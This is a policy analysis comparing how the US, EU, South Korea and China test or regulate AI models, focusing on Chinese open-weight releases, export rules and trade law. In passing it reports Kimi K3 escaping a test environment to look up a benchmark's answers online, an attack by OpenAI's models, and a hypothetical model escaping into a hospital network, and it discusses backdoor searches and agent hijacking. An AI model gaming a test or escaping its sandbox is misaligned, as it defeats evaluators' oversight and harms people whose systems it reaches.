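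Many signatories would profit from widespread use of open models. Nvidia sells the processors that run them, and Yao compares its position to selling shovels in a gold rush. Microsoft and Amazon rent out computing power. DoorDash, another signatory, plans to give routine work to cheap Chinese models while keeping its most sensitive tasks with an American provider, according to Gioino. Profit is a less obvious motive for OpenAI and Google, which mainly sell closed models. Two days before the letter came out, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) had placed OpenAI among the opponents of open models, but OpenAI and Google both signed within days of the letter's publication.

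That left Anthropic as the only frontier lab that declined to sign, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). In a response posted on Anthropic's website on 27 July, Amodei opposed a ban on open-weight models. He called for mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt. Anthropic also wants the government to have the power to block high-risk releases, according to Gao's report in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (2026).

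Amodei separates the dangers much as this section does. His greatest fear is that an authoritarian government will build the most powerful AI and use it for military dominance or repression. A model's origin is central to that fear, but a review of public models would hardly help, because the most dangerous model might be one that a company trains in secret and hands to the Chinese army. He instead proposes limits on chip sales and action against industrial-scale distillation. His second fear is misuse and misalignment, which he proposes to address through testing. He thinks a model's nationality makes no difference to these dangers and that open weights may make them worse.

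Amodei's main disagreement with the letter is over whether wide access helps defenders more than attackers. The letter's argument is based on open-source software, where many people read the code and fix the flaws they find. The comparison is weaker for models, because a developer who improves a model's safeguards cannot make a criminal install the new version. Amodei's example from biology is stronger, although it concerns an ability that models may not yet have. He says the extra risk from open models "should emerge from testing, rather than be decided in advance", which is sensible whichever side is right about access.

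Anthropic has an obvious interest in this position because its closed models compete with cheap open ones. David Sacks, the Trump adviser, has warned that scrutiny of open models could become regulatory capture, in which established companies use safety rules to keep out competitors. Amodei denies a protectionist motive and points out that a ban on American businesses using Chinese models would protect his company without stopping criminals. But the same test could be harder on his competitors. After a bad result, Anthropic can add filters or restrict access, while the developer of an open-weight model may have to withhold the weights.

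He also concedes that testing would have to be global to be effective, which would require the Chinese government's agreement. He thinks China could agree because it, too, has reason to fear AI-made biological weapons. Without that agreement, his rule would bind American developers of open models but not Chinese ones.

The White House has published a security case for its review but not for the exemption. In the executive order, it presents the review as a way to work with companies to strengthen American systems against attack, and it promises to avoid "overly burdensome regulation". National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross has argued for flexibility, saying that a regulatory regime would be out of date within 48 hours of completing its process, according to Guancha's *硅谷被告知，中国开放权重模型将无需接受美方安全测试* (2026). That is a reason to revise tests often, but not a reason to test closed models rather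 than open ones.

Yao, who works at Fudan University in Shanghai, gives a practical reason for the exemption. The maker of a closed model controls its weights and release date, so the government can deal with one company, while a released open model has countless users. This explains why open models are difficult to test after release, but before release Nvidia controls its weights as fully as OpenAI does. Yao also thinks the White House was balancing Anthropic's commercial interests against Nvidia's, and the administration has its own stake in American "global AI dominance", a stated aim of the order. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), drawing on American press reports, says that exempt open models might face review later if their abilities increase sharply. That would bring the policy closer to Amodei's.

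*Red Lines* comes closest to a case for treating Chinese models more strictly. Remler argues that Western researchers and regulators have focused on American companies and given Chinese developers "a free pass". He wants the government to judge models by what they can do, however far they trail the American leaders, because a model that can run a cyberattack by itself is dangerous even if a better one exists. He recommends that the Commerce Department publish a risk assessment within 72 hours of each major Chinese release, covering at least agent hijacking, jailbreaking and censorship. He also recommends that Congress give CAISI $10–20 million a year for the work.

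Part of his complaint is already out of date. He wrote in June that UK AISI had never mentioned a Chinese model in its publications, but in July it published a joint assessment of Kimi K3 with CAISI. He also claims that the gravest risks come from Communist Party rule, but much of his evidence on hacking concerns capable models with weak safeguards. That evidence supports testing any such model, domestic or foreign. The Chinese state's legal powers are a reason to also search for hidden behaviour and ask harder questions about the supplier.

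CNAS's technology programme exists to "secure America's edge", and a report on Chinese threats suits that mission, though CNAS has no model to sell. The philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving paid for the work, but CNAS says it keeps control of its conclusions. Remler's proposals would also leave a difference in timing. His 72 hours begin when a Chinese model is released, by which time anyone may have downloaded it, whereas the August framework asks the leading American companies to submit their models before launch.

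## Deciding which developers can be reached before release

The practical argument for leaving foreign models out of a pre-release review is that Washington cannot order a company in Beijing to hand over an unreleased model, and that nobody can recall the copies once a developer has published a model's weights. UK AISI, quoted in The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, wrote that the growing hacking ability of open models creates "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

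Lack of legal power is a weaker reason than it seems for treating foreign developers differently, because the August framework does not compel American developers either. Officials can put more informal pressure on OpenAI than on Alibaba, but they could still invite Alibaba to submit a model and would lose nothing if it refused. Acceptance would be more awkward, because officials would have to decide how much of a classified result to share with a Chinese company.

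Nationality is also an imperfect guide to which developers will cooperate. Google DeepMind, which is based in London, signed one of CAISI's testing agreements in May. The French company Mistral and the Chinese company Alibaba are both foreign to the United States, but Mistral probably has less to fear from an American test.

### What a review can achieve for each kind of model

Officials may be able to learn what a model can do even if they have no power over its developer, but they usually need the developer's agreement to delay the release or get a fault fixed. The table shows how this applies to an American review.

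| Kind of model, seen from the US | Can officials learn what it can do? | Can they delay its release? | Can they get a fault fixed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic closed | Yes, before launch, often with safeguards reduced | Yes, in practice by asking | Yes, before or after launch |
| Domestic open | Yes, before launch, if they ask for the model and the developer agrees | Probably, by asking; an order would face free-speech objections | Yes, until the developer publishes the weights; later fixes miss existing copies |
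| Foreign closed | Yes, after launch, by buying access; earlier only with the developer's help | No, but American cloud companies could wait before offering it | Only if the developer agrees, though the fix then reaches every user |
| Foreign open | Yes, from a downloaded copy; earlier only through the developer's own service or with its help | No, but American hosts and sharing sites could wait before offering it | Only if the developer agrees, and later fixes miss existing copies |

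Foreign models accessed through the developer's service are harder to test but easier to fix than models that can be downloaded. American testers who buy access to Qwen4-Max have to work through any filters Alibaba has added, but if they persuade Alibaba that something is wrong, it can repair the model for everyone at once. Testers can run any test they like on a downloaded copy of Kimi K3, but Moonshot AI cannot repair the copies that other people already have.

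Moonshot and Z.ai launched Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 before publishing the weights, which makes it easier for reviewers to reach them before the weights are public. During such a gap, anyone can test the model as a customer, and the developer can still change the weights before they spread. A tester who found a serious fault as quickly as UK AISI and CAISI assessed Kimi K3 could ask the developer to fix it or postpone publication. But the developer chooses whether to leave a gap, and a company that disliked the attention could publish the weights on the first day.

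### Hosts, sharing sites and product makers

Officials can also approach the companies that distribute a foreign model to American users. According to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*, Moonshot put the weights on Hugging Face and the technical report on GitHub. Hugging Face is an American company and GitHub belongs to Microsoft, so officials can talk to both without Moonshot's consent.

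A model-sharing site could agree to hold back any model above a set level of ability until government testers had spent, for example, two weeks with it. It could also show the test results on the download page and remove versions altered to strip out the safeguards. But Moonshot could post the same files on its own website or on ModelScope, a Chinese sharing site run by Alibaba. Forkast put Kimi K3's weights at 1.4 terabytes, which would take a little over three hours to download on a one-gigabit connection. Anyone who has the files can copy them for others or run them on offline machines.

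Altered copies are harder to control than exact ones. A site can recognise an exact copy by its hash, a short string computed from the file's contents, but changing a single weight changes the hash. Users often alter weights for innocent reasons, such as quantization, which stores each weight with less precision so that the model fits on cheaper machines. The Senate's defence bill for 2027, which would bar the Pentagon from using certain Chinese models, would therefore also cover "derivative models". According to Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, these are models substantially derived from a restricted one by fine-tuning (further training), distillation, quantization or merging it with another model. That may work for a Pentagon contractor, who can be asked where its model came from. A sharing site has much less information to identify a retrained model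 that an anonymous account uploads under a new name.

Some cloud companies offer ready-made models that customers can use without installing anything. These companies could wait for a government test before offering a foreign model, and could screen requests for signs of an attack, which would restore some of the system-level safeguards that a downloaded copy lacks. Cloud companies also rent out processors on which customers run whatever they like. The government could ask these companies to verify the identity of anyone renting enough machines to run a model of Kimi K3's size. But inspecting what those customers do would take away much of the privacy they are paying for, and a criminal could avoid these checks by renting from a company in another country or using stolen access.

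A software company that builds a foreign model into its product could tell its customers which model it uses, test the finished product and replace the model if testers found a serious fault. This would make its customers safer, but it wouldn't stop a criminal from using the model for hacking, because the criminal doesn't need the product to use the model.

These controls on intermediaries therefore protect a model's users better than they protect the people attacked with it. A hospital that buys software built on a Chinese model benefits if somebody has checked the model for hidden behaviour or vulnerability to agent hijacking, but that check does little to stop an attacker who has downloaded the model elsewhere. The controls suit the dangers that come from a model's origin, since those fall mainly on its users, and are less useful against hacking, which is the focus of the American review.

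A short hold before a model goes on an American site could still be worthwhile if software makers used the time to fix flaws. The hold need not depend on nationality, since Hugging Face could hold an Nvidia model for the same two weeks as a Moonshot one. But defenders would have to wait too. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, told the UN Security Council in September that his team had tried to use closed American models against the summer's attack by OpenAI's models, but that the closed models' safeguards blocked the team. The team used an open Chinese model instead, according to Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*. Delangue's company depends on open models, but his example shows a real drawback of making them harder to get.

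### Why American open models need a separate defence

None of the difficulties of reaching Moonshot apply to Nvidia. Officials could have asked the company to submit its strongest open models before publication. The case for doing so is stronger because nobody can recall published weights, so Nvidia has to find any dangerous fault before it publishes.

Any user can remove an open model's safeguards after release, which is the main security argument against testing such models. This is a good reason not to rely much on tests of the safeguards, but testing what the model can do would still be informative. A developer that learned its model was unexpectedly good at writing exploits could retrain it, keep the weights private or warn software makers about the flaws the model had found.

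The US government has also wanted more open models for some time. MacCarthy and Schonander note in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026) that the United States places no restrictions on open models, as a Biden administration report recommended in July 2024. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration said these models had "geostrategic value" and promised a supportive environment for them. This support is a stronger reason to keep any test quick and cheap than to offer no test, because a developer could take part in a voluntary test and still publish on schedule.

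Compulsion would raise a legal problem because American courts are very reluctant to allow prior restraint, meaning a government order that stops someone from publishing. In 1999 a federal appeals panel held in *Bernstein v. United States* that encryption source code was protected speech and that the government could not require a licence to publish it. The court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, and the government loosened its rules before a new ruling. In 2000 a different appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* that the First Amendment protects source code. A developer ordered to keep its weights private would probably rely on both cases.

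The government could reply that programmers read source code to understand ideas, while nobody can read trillions of weights that way. It could cite *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, in which a third appeals court agreed in 2001 that computer code is speech but upheld a ban on posting a program that broke the copy protection on DVDs. The court reasoned that the ban targeted what the program did. The government could also cite a 1979 case in which a federal judge, on national security grounds, blocked the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works. But the government dropped that case after similar information appeared elsewhere.

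It is unclear which of these lines a court would follow for model weights. A court would be more likely to uphold a narrow order covering a model shown to pose a grave danger than a rule requiring every open model to wait for approval. Export law, which the Commerce Department used against Anthropic, would be difficult to use instead because its regulations generally exclude software that is already public.

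These doubts are a good reason to leave open models out of a mandatory review. But the August framework is voluntary, so the doubts do little to explain why it leaves out Nvidia. Officials should defend that exemption as a way to encourage American open models.

### Foreign developers who act without an order

Western testers examined Kimi K3 before its weights were public, but this is weak evidence that Moonshot cooperated, because customers could already use the model by then. UK AISI and CAISI do not say in their assessment how they got access. They tested the American closed models with system-level safeguards switched off, which normally requires the developer's help. They reported that Kimi K3's safeguards, by contrast, failed to prevent attempts at hacking, and that the way the model was hosted limited their tests. This suggests that they used the model as ordinary customers, without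 Moonshot's help, but doesn't prove it.

Moonshot's next release, Kimi K3.1 Pro, is better evidence. The company launched it on 23 October and promised the weights by 4 November. According to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, Moonshot had removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data. It said it did this to avoid pushing the limits of what freely available models can do.

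Moonshot measured the effect with its own test, in which a model tries to exploit real software flaws. A version trained without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version solved 81%. By Moonshot's measurement, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, a rival open model, scored 85.7%. The cuts therefore took Moonshot's model from above DeepSeek's score to below it, which fits the reason Moonshot gave.

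The cut was modest. Kimi K3 had solved only 33.3% of the same tasks, so people who downloaded K3.1 Pro still got a far better hacking tool than Moonshot AI had offered in July. Moonshot made K3.1 Pro by giving K3 much more training, and a skilled team with the weights might recover some of the lost ability by training the new model further on the kind of material Moonshot left out, though it is unclear how much that would cost.

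Nobody had ordered Moonshot to do this, but it was under pressure. In July the White House had accused the company of using banned Nvidia chips, and in August Kimi K3 had drawn criticism for escaping a test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online. For two months there had been talk in Washington of putting Chinese developers on the Entity List, which restricts what American companies may sell to listed firms. Zhou reported that the government had not done so as of mid-October. Moonshot may have hoped to look responsible to American officials, or to customers who worry about hacking, or it may simply have been concerned about misuse.

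Whatever its motive, Moonshot, a Chinese developer, measured a dangerous ability before publishing a model and accepted a lower score to reduce it. Inviting such a company to have its models tested before release might therefore be worthwhile. But Moonshot chose the test, the size of the cut and the acceptable level itself. Outside testers with early access could have checked whether 81% was low enough.

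### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The Chinese government has the power over Moonshot and Alibaba that the US government lacks, so an agreement between them could in principle get Chinese models tested before release. Talks began at the leaders' summit in Beijing in May 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said there that the two sides would set up a protocol to keep criminals and other non-state actors from exploiting the most powerful models (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*).

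In September, during Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the U.S. and Chinese governments agreed on a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which are nearly identical apart from the American use of "super intelligence". The dialogue is to "exchange views on risks and benefits", and neither quoted passage mentions testing models.

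The incident channel would be useful mainly after something had gone wrong. If a Chinese model escaped from a test and got into an American hospital's network, Beijing could warn Washington that it was an accident rather than an attack. Even that is not yet assured, as EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public information about who would staff the channel, which incidents would count or what should happen after an alert.

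The dialogue may deal more directly with testing. On 10 November Bessent said he expected it to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes noted that China's public summary of the September agreement did not list this subject. Exchanging methods would not let either country's officials test the other's unreleased models.

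Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, while Trump opposed global rules that he said could constrain the technology, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Bessent said the next day that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That agreement concerns military use and would not get a commercial model tested before release. As the governments have described them, the incident channel does not cover model testing, and the dialogue covers at most a discussion of how to test models.

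MacCarthy and Schonander think the United States and China should aim for discussion for now. They want technical experts from both governments to compare testing protocols and red-teaming methods regularly, with neither side making its safety work conditional on concessions from the other. They would keep open-source policy out of the talks, because China would see pressure on its open models as an attempt to hold back its industry, and because Washington does not restrict American open models. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official whom they cite, thinks the talks should go further and aim for agreements that place some constraints on China's AI development and modest ones on American abilities.

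McGuire's aim would do more to reduce the danger if China accepted it, but he would have to explain what Chinese officials could inspect in return. Anthropic has refused a Chinese think tank's request for access to Mythos, and an analyst quoted by MacCarthy and Schonander called Chinese access to the latest American models "politically radioactive". Exchanging methods avoids that problem and has some support in China. A Chinese expert quoted in *China US launch AI dialogue* called a sweeping framework unrealistic and proposed technical exchanges on safety evaluation instead.

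Its value to Americans would depend on whether Chinese authorities used the methods on models such as Kimi K3.1 Pro before publication and acted on what they found. American officials could also share little about their classified benchmarks, because a developer that knew the questions could train its model to do badly on them.

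## Comparing how other governments draw the line

The European Union regulates foreign developers without their governments' help because its AI Act attaches duties to supplying a model in Europe. Alibaba, OpenAI and Mistral therefore have the same obligations there if they offer the same kind of model. South Korea has a similar but lighter law. China reviews AI services before its own public can use them, and in October 2026 it proposed licensing the export of some models too. All three governments apply their domestic rules when a model enters their market, whereas the American framework reaches few foreign developers because it applies when a model leaves the laboratory.

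### The European rule, from its text

Under Article 2, the EU AI Act applies to anyone who places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever they are based. Placing a model on the market means supplying it for the first time for distribution or use in the EU as part of a commercial activity, whether or not users pay. According to the Act's recitals, this includes offering the model through downloads or an API. Moonshot AI could therefore come under the Act without an office or a paying customer in Europe.

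The EU AI Act requires all makers of general-purpose models to adopt a policy for obeying EU copyright law and publish a summary of their training data. Most must also keep technical documentation and give information to the companies that build on their models. If a model poses "systemic risk", Article 55 also requires its developer to reduce the risks, report serious incidents, protect the model from theft, and evaluate it, including by trying to make it misbehave. These duties are binding, unlike the American review. But the developer does the testing and does not have to wait for a government test before launch.

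Under the EU's AI Act, a model poses systemic risk if its abilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. That standard moves as models improve, much like the American "state-of-the-art", so the Act also sets a fixed one by presuming systemic risk once training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps a processor performs. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing that threshold or learning that it will, which can be well before launch, and may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, for instance because of its abilities or its number of business users.

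The fixed threshold is easy to apply but can miss capable models. A common estimate of training compute multiplies the number of active parameters (those used at each step) by the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data, and then by six. DeepSeek reported 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens for its V3 model, which gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the threshold. DeepSeek-R1, which startled the American industry in January 2025, was V3 with comparatively little further training, so the presumption probably missed the best-known Chinese model of its day. That was because of the amount of compute used, not DeepSeek's nationality, though American limits on chip sales give Chinese developers an extra reason to train efficiently.

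A developer that publishes a model's weights under a free and open-source licence, along with information on its architecture and use, need not prepare the technical documentation or the information for other companies. The copyright and training-data duties still apply, and models with systemic risk are not exempt from any of the duties. Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a licence also does not qualify if it requires certain commercial users to negotiate separate terms. Some recent Chinese licences have this requirement, according to the House committees, so those models may not count as open source in Europe even though anyone can download them.

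The Act treats foreign developers differently on one point. Article 54 requires a company outside the EU to appoint a representative inside it before placing a model on the EU market. The representative checks that the documentation exists, keeps a copy for ten years and answers the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. It must resign if the developer breaks the rules, and tell the AI Office why. Makers of open-source models are exempt unless the model poses systemic risk. The requirement gives the AI Office a contact within the EU for foreign developers such as Alibaba, as it already has for Mistral, which is based in Paris.

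The guidelines also address whose model it is after another company retrains it, a question an American rule would face too. As a rule of thumb, a company that modifies a model becomes its provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. If a developer clearly excludes Europe from its distribution, the provider's duties pass to any company that builds the model into a product for Europeans. A Chinese developer could use such an exclusion to avoid the Act.

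### How far the European rule has reached Chinese developers

The AI Office gained the power to enforce the duties on model makers on 2 August 2026, a year after they took effect. Gao (2026) explained in Yicai's *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* that the Office can now demand documents, evaluate models, order corrections and have a model taken off the market. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (2026). Models on the market before August 2025, including DeepSeek-R1, have until August 2027 to comply.

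By early December, publicly known enforcement consisted mainly of requests for information. The AI Office sent the first formal requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, whose firm acts as a representative for model makers, wrote that the AI Office expected companies to have appointed a representative by that date. *More than 30 AI companies were covered by the European Commission's first inspections* reported that the requests concerned safety, copyright and transparency, and that the Commission had not named the recipients. Mondaq's *AI round up August 2026* (2026) said that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had reportedly received requests about their security practices.

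On 11 September, European Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, noted that the Commission had not previously raised a recall in connection with specific incidents. The incidents this time involved OpenAI's agents, so the first such public threat under the law concerned an American company.

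None of this shows whether Chinese developers comply, but the evidence on voluntary codes is clearer. Companies can demonstrate compliance by signing the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, whose signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. The first list of signatories, published in August 2025, included no Chinese developers. About 190 organisations had signed a separate code on labelling AI-generated content by August 2026, but the only Chinese company Zhang (2026) could name among them, in *欧盟的“有条件需要”* on the Chinese site Huxiu, was the computer maker Lenovo. But declining to sign is not a breach, and Meta also declined to sign the general-purpose code.

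Earlier privacy disputes give a better idea of how a Chinese developer behaves under pressure. In January 2025 Italy's data protection authority blocked DeepSeek's app after the company said that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. When South Korea's regulator raised similar concerns in February, DeepSeek appointed a local representative, admitted shortcomings and suspended new downloads of its app until April. The difference suggests that a foreign developer's cooperation depends partly on how much it wants access to the market, although both cases affected only the app and not the downloadable weights.

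Europe can offer foreign developers customers. Zhang reports that the German engineering company Siemens is building Alibaba's Qwen models into its industrial software. Alibaba could lose such business if the AI Office restricted its models, which may worry it more than a fine that European officials would struggle to collect in China. A restriction would be less of a deterrent to a start-up that publishes its weights and earns nothing in Europe.

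The AI Office also has few staff for this work. Its evaluation unit had 36 people, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reported that by October the Commission faced criticism within the EU over the pace and resourcing of enforcement. A small office will be tempted to start with the companies that respond to it. If it does, a formally origin-neutral rule will burden American and European developers most.

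### South Korea's law and the complaint about it

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It also applies to conduct abroad that affects the Korean market or Korean users. Companies must tell users when they are dealing with generative AI and label its output, and they have further duties for "high-impact" uses such as medical care and loan decisions. Safety duties begin at 10^26 operations of training compute, ten times the European figure. Developers of models above that level must identify and reduce risks throughout the model's life and report the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. When the law took effect, officials thought no model anywhere yet met the test.

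A foreign company without a Korean address must appoint a local representative if it passes any of three thresholds: total revenue of 1 trillion won (roughly $700 million) in the previous year, 10 billion won from AI services, or an average of one million Korean users a day. The press at the time expected this requirement to apply to Google and OpenAI.

On paper, the law mostly doesn't burden Korean start-ups more than foreign ones, though they complain that it does. A small foreign developer owes Korean users the same labels as a small Korean one, and the duty to appoint a representative falls only on foreign companies. But the ministry can send an inspector to a start-up in Seoul, while a foreign company below the thresholds has no one in the country to receive an order. Startup Alliance, a Korean industry group, surveyed 101 AI start-ups before the law took effect and found that only about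 2% had a compliance plan. This shows that domestic firms were unprepared, but it isn't evidence that their foreign rivals escape the law, and there has been little enforcement to judge by. The maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,000, and the ministry promised not to impose any for at least a year.

Korea's thresholds spare small foreign firms an expense that might keep them out of the country. But they also let a capable model from a small foreign laboratory reach Korean users before anyone in Korea is accountable for it. The EU avoids this for the most dangerous models by requiring a representative regardless of the company's size.

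### China's review of services for its own public

China already requires something close to a pre-release review, mainly of a model's output. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services have applied since August 2023 to services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. If a service could influence public opinion, its provider must complete a security assessment and file details with the authorities, and in practice regulators expect both before launch.

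A February 2024 technical standard describes the assessment. The provider assembles at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk, including subversion, discrimination and privacy violations. At least 90% of a sample of answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a set of questions that it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a set that it should answer. These tests would reveal little about whether the model could break into a hospital's network.

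A foreign developer could in principle seek approval, since the measures do not ban foreign models by name, but its model would have to follow the same political rules, including a duty to uphold "core socialist values". Regulators can have a foreign service blocked if it breaks Chinese law. Under the 2024 standard, companies building on someone else's model also had to use one already filed with the authorities, so an unregistered American model could not reach the market through them. Apple turned to Alibaba for AI features on iPhones in China.

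American companies contribute to this separation, since OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their services in mainland China. Still, China shows that a rule can apply equally to everyone and leave foreign companies almost no way to enter the market. A review's questions can discriminate even when every company has to answer them, so judging its fairness requires examining the questions as well as the list of companies.

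The measures do not cover a laboratory that develops a model but offers no service to the Chinese public. They give little assurance to foreigners who download Chinese weights, because regulators need only check services offered to the public in China.

### The export rules that China proposed in October

A newer policy, Announcement No. 48, does concern those files. The commerce and science ministries issued it on 16 October 2026, and it proposes additions to China's list of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. Xinhua's *China mulls banning, restricting export of some AI, biomedicine, photovoltaic technologies* (2026) reports 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, and a 15 November deadline for comments. Xinhua's Chinese-language report, *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (2026), lists AI-driven generation of malicious code among the proposed bans and AI-assisted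 discovery of software flaws among the proposed restrictions.

According to *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026), Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster, gave the thresholds for large models as more than 10^26 operations of training compute, more than 2 trillion parameters, or abilities among the global top ten. Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 2.8 trillion parameters, exceeds the parameter threshold. Models trained on what China classes as "important data" would face restrictions whatever their size, and models trained on "core data" could not be taken abroad at all.

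However, the draft restricts open models much less than those thresholds suggest. Developers who publish restricted technology as open source would get a nearly automatic licence, and anything already public would be exempt. Running a restricted model on a customer's machines abroad would count as an export, but selling access through an API or an app would not. The draft also does not go as far as the limits on foreign access that officials had discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, according to a July Reuters report cited in AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026).

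The policy has required exporters to register certain transfers since 16 October, but its bans and licence requirements will not take effect until the list is final.

| Activity | Position under Chinese rules |
|---|---|
| Offering generative AI to the public in mainland China | In force since 2023: security assessment and filing for services that could influence opinion |
| Exporting a listed AI technology | In force since 16 October 2026: registration beforehand |
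| Publishing the weights of a restricted model | Proposed: nearly automatic licence |
| Installing a restricted model on a foreign customer's machines | Proposed: export licence |
| Exporting a model trained on "core data" | Proposed: ban |
| Selling access to a restricted model through an API or app | Outside the proposed controls on large models |
| Using weights that are already public | Outside the proposed controls |

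Yuyuan Tantian said that DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, had already registered and obtained the right to publish models and license them abroad. Neither company immediately confirmed this to Reuters.

Registration matters to other governments because it requires some Chinese developers to report to officials before exporting their technology. Beijing could then ask what a model can do, and even have it tested. The ministry's public explanation includes no such plan, and officials who grant a licence almost as soon as they receive the application have little time for testing. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, argued in August that China had not yet decided how to balance openness against control. The draft suggests that China still prefers openness but wants to be able to tighten control later.

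The Chinese draft could also conflict with European law. The AI Office can ask a developer for access to a model, including its source code, through an API or by other means. API access would raise no difficulty under the draft, but a developer might need a Chinese export licence before handing over unpublished weights.

### What trade law forbids

A government may break its trade commitments if it tests foreign models more strictly than its own, but generally not if it tests only domestic ones. The main agreement covering software supplied over the internet is the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS), which the World Trade Organization (WTO) administers. In sectors where a country has accepted national treatment, it must treat foreign services and suppliers no less favourably than similar domestic ones. The United States has broad commitments on computer services. Downloadable model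 weights are harder to classify because governments have never settled whether a free download is a good, a service or neither.

National treatment requires a government to treat foreign companies at least as well as domestic ones, but it allows the government to treat them better. If Washington asks OpenAI for an unreleased model and leaves Alibaba alone, China has no grounds for complaint under this rule. OpenAI might feel wronged, but only governments can bring WTO cases, and the United States would be the defendant. The August framework's uneven burden is therefore a matter for American politics and courts.

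The representative that Europe and South Korea require is harder to judge, since only foreign companies have to pay for one. Under a footnote to the national treatment article, countries need not compensate foreign suppliers for disadvantages inherent in being foreign, and lacking a local address seems to be one. South Korea also has a trade agreement with the United States that forbids requiring a "representative office" as a condition for supplying services across the border. An appointed agent is probably not an office, but an American company could ask its government to argue that it is.

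Treating foreign countries differently from one another raises a separate problem under the WTO's most-favoured-nation rule. A member must treat services from another member no less favourably than similar services from any other country, apart from exemptions it has listed. Requiring tests for Chinese models but not for equally capable French ones would invite a complaint from China. CAISI searches only adversaries' models for backdoors, but this practice is less open to challenge while government staff are examining a downloaded copy, because the developer does not have to do anything. A rule that kept the model off American cloud services until the search was over would be easier to challenge.

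China brings such cases at the WTO and wins some. The weekly trade bulletin of Shenzhen's WTO affairs centre (2026) reported in August that the WTO had ruled against Türkiye's restrictions on Chinese electric vehicles.

A government found to have discriminated can still invoke an exception. One group of exceptions covers measures needed for purposes such as public order, safety and privacy, as long as the government does not discriminate arbitrarily between countries in similar conditions. A test for hidden behaviour might qualify if officials could explain why the risk is greater in the models they chose to test.

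The security exception is broader in some ways. It lets a country take action "which it considers necessary" for its essential security interests, but only in listed circumstances. The most relevant of these is a war or "other emergency in international relations". Governments argued for decades over whether a country could simply declare that it had met these conditions.

A WTO panel gave the first ruling on this in April 2019, in *Russia – Traffic in Transit*. Ukraine had challenged Russian restrictions on goods passing through Russia to Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan. Russia argued that the exception put the matter beyond the panel's authority. The panel disagreed, ruling that it could decide whether an emergency existed because that was a question of fact. It said that ordinary political or economic disputes were not enough, and that an emergency meant something like armed conflict, latent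 armed conflict, heightened tension or crisis, or general instability in or around a state.

The panel let a country largely define its own essential security interests, but the country must do so in good faith, and its measures must be at least plausibly connected to those interests. The further the situation is from armed conflict, the more precisely the country must explain those interests. Russia won because its relations with Ukraine since 2014 plainly amounted to an emergency.

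The plausibility test would be easy to pass for AI. Searching a rival state's models for backdoors before hospitals install them is obviously connected to security, though testing for political bias in answers about Taiwan would take more explaining. Showing an emergency would be harder. In December 2022 a panel rejected an American security defence of a rule requiring importers to label Hong Kong goods as Chinese, because it did not consider relations strained enough. To defend a rule against Chinese models, the United States would have to show an emergency in its relations with China, even though the two governments opened an AI dialogue in September 2026. The United States rejects this reading altogether and maintains that each country judges its own security needs.

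The United States also risks little by losing a WTO case. The WTO's appeals body has been unable to hear cases since December 2019 because the United States blocked the appointment of new judges, so a country that loses can stop a ruling from taking effect by appealing it. The United States did so after the Hong Kong decision. The EU and China have agreed to use a substitute appeals process for disputes between them, which gives the EU more reason than the United States to keep its rules neutral.

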